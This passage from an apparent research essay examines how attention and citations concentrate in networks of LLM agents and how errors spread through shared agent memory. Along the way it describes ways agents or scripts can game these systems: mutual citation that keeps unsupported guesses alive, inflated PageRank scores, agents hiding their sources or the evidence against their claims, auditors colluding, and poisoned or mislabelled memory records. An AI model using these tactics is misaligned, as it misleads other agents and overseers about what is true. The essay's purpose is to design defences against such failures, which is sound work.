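In a larger experiment, 500 agents saw the counts and 500 did not. Those who saw counts chose 73 different papers, and those who didn't chose 90. In an average community, 80% of selections went to 13 papers when agents saw counts and to 23 when they didn't. The most popular papers were largely the same either way, so the counts mainly strengthened preferences the agents already shared. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were choosing what to read rather than what to cite.

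Each agent in these experiments saw every abstract. A feed that shows only some posts could make an early lead more valuable, because agents can't cite what they don't see. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated agents that wrote papers and cited earlier ones. Usually, a few papers collect most of the citations. Recommending random papers to the agents disrupted this pattern more than hiding the citation counts did.

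Agents might also favor items because they are at the top of a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most language models showed little of this bias when they could not see others' choices, and less than people did. Shuffling a feed alone would therefore probably not prevent herding if the counts stayed visible, as they did in Chupilkin's shuffled lists.

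### How attention concentrates on deployed networks

Upvotes on Moltbook are extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts, on a scale where 0 means everyone has an equal share and a value close to 1 means one member of a large group has everything. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites another analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.6% of upvotes.

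Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments got no upvotes. Posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes, so voting did little to push bad posts down.

Early accounts collected more upvotes, which resembles the advantage in Chupilkin's experiment, but they also had more time to collect them. The median account in *Let There Be Claws* was active for only 2.48 minutes. Upvotes also differ from citations because an agent can upvote a post without using anything in it.

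Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, report that agents post more after their most upvoted post. They measured the share of each agent's posts that came after that post. This share would also be high if agents' most upvoted posts tended to come early, during the busy launch, so it doesn't show that upvotes made agents post more.

A few agents also produce much of the content. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that the top 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the text on Moltbook, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. On the Mycel Network, 7 of 22 agents wrote 81% of the traces. Mycel Network says these seven also received most of the citations, but gives no counts.

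Concentrated attention can be useful if it goes to the most capable agents. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes this as efficient specialisation, but warns that concentration can also exclude capable agents from important channels. Vote totals alone can't distinguish efficient specialisation from this kind of exclusion.

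### Foundations that nobody cites

Agents may stop citing an item because they all take it for granted. Suppose an agent noted months ago that the shop's error monitor records universal time while its release record uses local time. The other agents now routinely convert the times without citing the note. With λ at 0.9, even a note they once cited every cycle disappears 38 cycles after its last citation, or a little over three hours in the checkout feed. A new agent could then blame the wrong release for the errors.

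Mycel's operators describe this kind of loss as a consequence of their system but give no example of it. The loss would be hard to notice, because the agents that know about the time difference would keep working correctly.

### Remixes that keep each other alive

Agents F and G both repeat D's guess that a database fault broke the checkout. Suppose they cite each other's posts every five cycles, or 25 minutes. With λ at 0.9, each post's weight falls from 1 to 0.59 before the first citation, then climbs until it swings between about 1.44 and 2.44. The system drops a post only when its weight falls below 0.2, so both posts survive indefinitely. They would survive even if each were cited only once every 75 minutes. E's log reading, which nobody cites, disappears after 80 minutes.

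A more elaborate score can have the same problem. Mycel Network's specification describes using PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly ranked items, and says that agents can't game it because the citations come from other agents. But at PageRank's usual setting of 0.85, two posts that cite only each other each score about 6.7 times as much as a post nobody cites (1/(1 − 0.85)). The specification also acknowledges that the network doesn't block self-citations or invented citations when an agent publishes.

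### Which citations should count?

Agents refer to D's guess for different reasons. F repeats it, J praises it, K argues against it, and L reports that the database log shows no failed connections. If all four cite D's post, the decay rule counts each citation equally, so L's evidence against the guess helps keep it in the feed.

The next table compares ways of counting citations, using invented examples. A citation counts as independent support if the citing agent has separate evidence for the claim.

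| Post | All citations | Supporting citations | Independent support | Own outside source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent: checkouts are failing | 5 | 5 | 1 (E) | error monitor |
| D: the database is to blame | 4 | 2 | 0 | none |
| F and G: repeat D's guess | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | none |
| E: the card processor is timing out | 0 | 0 | 0 | payment log |
| L: the database connections are working | 0 | 0 | 0 | connection log |

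If the system ignores critical citations, D's guess still ranks ahead of both log readings. If it requires independent support, D loses that lead, but D, E and L then tie at zero. To keep the log readings, the system also has to count the outside source behind each post.

Li and colleagues used their benchmark for shared agent memory to test a rule that admitted a claim if it had at least one supporting citation and no visible contradiction. With all four models, the rule admitted a larger share of false claims than of true ones (67% against 53% with Claude Opus 5, for instance). With Qwen it admitted every false claim, because the agents cited evidence for their claims without revealing the evidence against them.

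Another approach is to count citations by line of descent, treating all posts that trace back to the same source or guess as one line. F and G would then gain nothing by citing each other, because their posts both descend from D's. Perfect records of descent would stop copies from counting twice, but they can't show whether a source is right.

Software can partly reconstruct missing records by grouping claims that entail each other. In the same benchmark, this grouping let through 10% of false claims supported by a reworded copy, while rules based on text similarity let through 60% to 90% with the same two models. The grouping still admitted most claims with independent support, probably because the separate accounts differed slightly in content. Very short reports, such as H's, could be mistaken for echoes.

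Discounting shared descent also gives agents an incentive to hide it. F's post adds nothing to the count if it cites D, but may look like a new line if F omits the citation. The software therefore needs its own log of what each agent read before writing. The log shows what an agent could have copied, but not which parts it used.

### Keeping the source passage with the claim

A citation can point to a document that doesn't support the claim. Mycel Network explains that after compression, an agent may be able to prove that it cited a document but not that the document said what the agent claimed. A Bluesky user suggested storing each claim with its original context and a permanent link to its source. The agent couldn't continue until the software had created this record. The operators were still building the system when they described it.

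In the checkout feed, D's record would contain the monitoring agent's post, and a reader could see that the post never mentions a database. E's record would contain lines from the payment log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording when an agent wrote an item, how it has changed, who has used it and whether other evidence conflicts with it. It calls this area of agent memory underdeveloped.

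When a claim matches the passage it cites, the agent has reported its source faithfully, but the source may still be wrong. Li and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a system that compares a new claim with its cited sources and with similar claims in memory. A-MemGuard rejected at most 18% of false claims, because most of them came with source text that supported them. With Claude Opus 5, it rejected no false claims but withheld about a third of the true ones.

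Trusting some kinds of source more than others worked better, but mislabelled sources easily defeated this approach. A rule that admitted claims from authoritative sources kept false answers to 6–9%, depending on the model. When the researchers then labelled reworded copies of false claims as official register documents instead of web text, the share of cases in which the answering agent repeated the falsehood rose from 0% to 70%.

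Citations can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers changed facts in an agent's memory, and 97% of the wrong answers that followed quoted the altered record. By the end of the conversations, 80% of the altered records were still in memory.

### Rotating audits

Mycel's agents now take turns checking one another's recent work against the original traces. An auditor that reads the original list of lessons should find 86, no matter how many traces repeat the figure 145. The audits had run for only a week when the operators described them, so there is no evidence yet that they catch errors people would miss.

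Copying can make an error easier for random audits to find. If auditors check 10% of posts at random, a claim that appears in six posts has a 47% chance of being checked at least once, compared with 10% for a claim that appears in one. But auditors have to compare each post with the original source. G's claim matches F's, and F's matches D's, so an auditor who compares each post only with the one before it would approve both G and F.

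Rotating auditors also does little good if they all run on the same model, because repeated readings by one model tend to miss the same faults, as Dong found with code. Mycel's agents use models from at least four providers, which may help. Two agents could still agree to approve each other's work, so assigning auditors at random would be safer than using a fixed schedule.

Checking may also take longer than writing. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on scientific problems for several weeks and estimated that fully reviewing the results would take months. They found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. Auditors of a network that produces this much text would have to choose what to check, perhaps starting with heavily cited claims that have no outside source, such as D's.

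### Making corrections reach the copies

Finding an error doesn't remove its copies. When Li and colleagues' shared memory contained one false claim and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. When the memory also contained a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of tests, rising to 42% when three or more false claims competed with one true claim. A correction may therefore work best before many echoes accumulate. All of this evidence about competing claims comes from one type of scenario.

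A correction doesn't have to compete for citations if it replaces the old record. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) distinguishes blocking a new record from superseding an old one. Superseding a record changes which version agents should retrieve. If the count of 86 had superseded 145, it would not have needed citations to survive. But an agent could replace a true claim with a false correction, so the system has to check who may make such changes and what evidence supports them.

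The replacement also has to reach posts that repeat the old claim. The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* points out that a retraction must reach every derived copy held by every agent that read the original, and that research on shared memory rarely tests whether it does.

Recording what each claim depends on would help. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent stores the basis for each of its verdicts and consults that record later. This was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls, but it worked only where the agent had recorded its reasons. In the checkout feed, L's log reading would lead the software to flag D's guess and then the posts by F and G that depend on it.

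### Protecting what others depend on

The same links could keep posts that others depend on from disappearing. The note about time zones, for example, would stay as long as any active post depended on it, even if nobody cited it again.

Sunjun (2026), a developer who runs a group of agents, uses a system along these lines. It scores each interpretation partly by how often agents use it and partly by its position among related items. Sunjun reports that such structural signals saved 55% of the items that a rule based only on use would have archived. There is no evidence that the saved items were useful, so the figure doesn't show that the signals helped. The system also lets general principles fade at 0.3 times the rate of observations about single cases.

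Protection by dependency fails if agents don't record what they depend on, which is how the time-zone note was lost. About three quarters of the claims by Li and colleagues' Claude Opus 5 agents depended on reading the shared memory, but the agents declared a dependency for only 189 of roughly 500 claims. The Qwen agents never declared any.

Software could instead treat everything in an agent's context as a dependency. But that would protect whatever agents happened to see, including popular echoes, and again favor posts that were seen early. A script could also protect its own post by publishing a hundred others that list it as a dependency.

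Another option is to keep remixes from becoming permanent. Like Liu, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) recommends writing summaries from the original records, but it also proposes discarding each summary after use. Agents would have to reread the originals each time, which takes more work, and an error in an original would remain. But an agent that needed the number of lessons would have to count them again instead of citing someone else's count.
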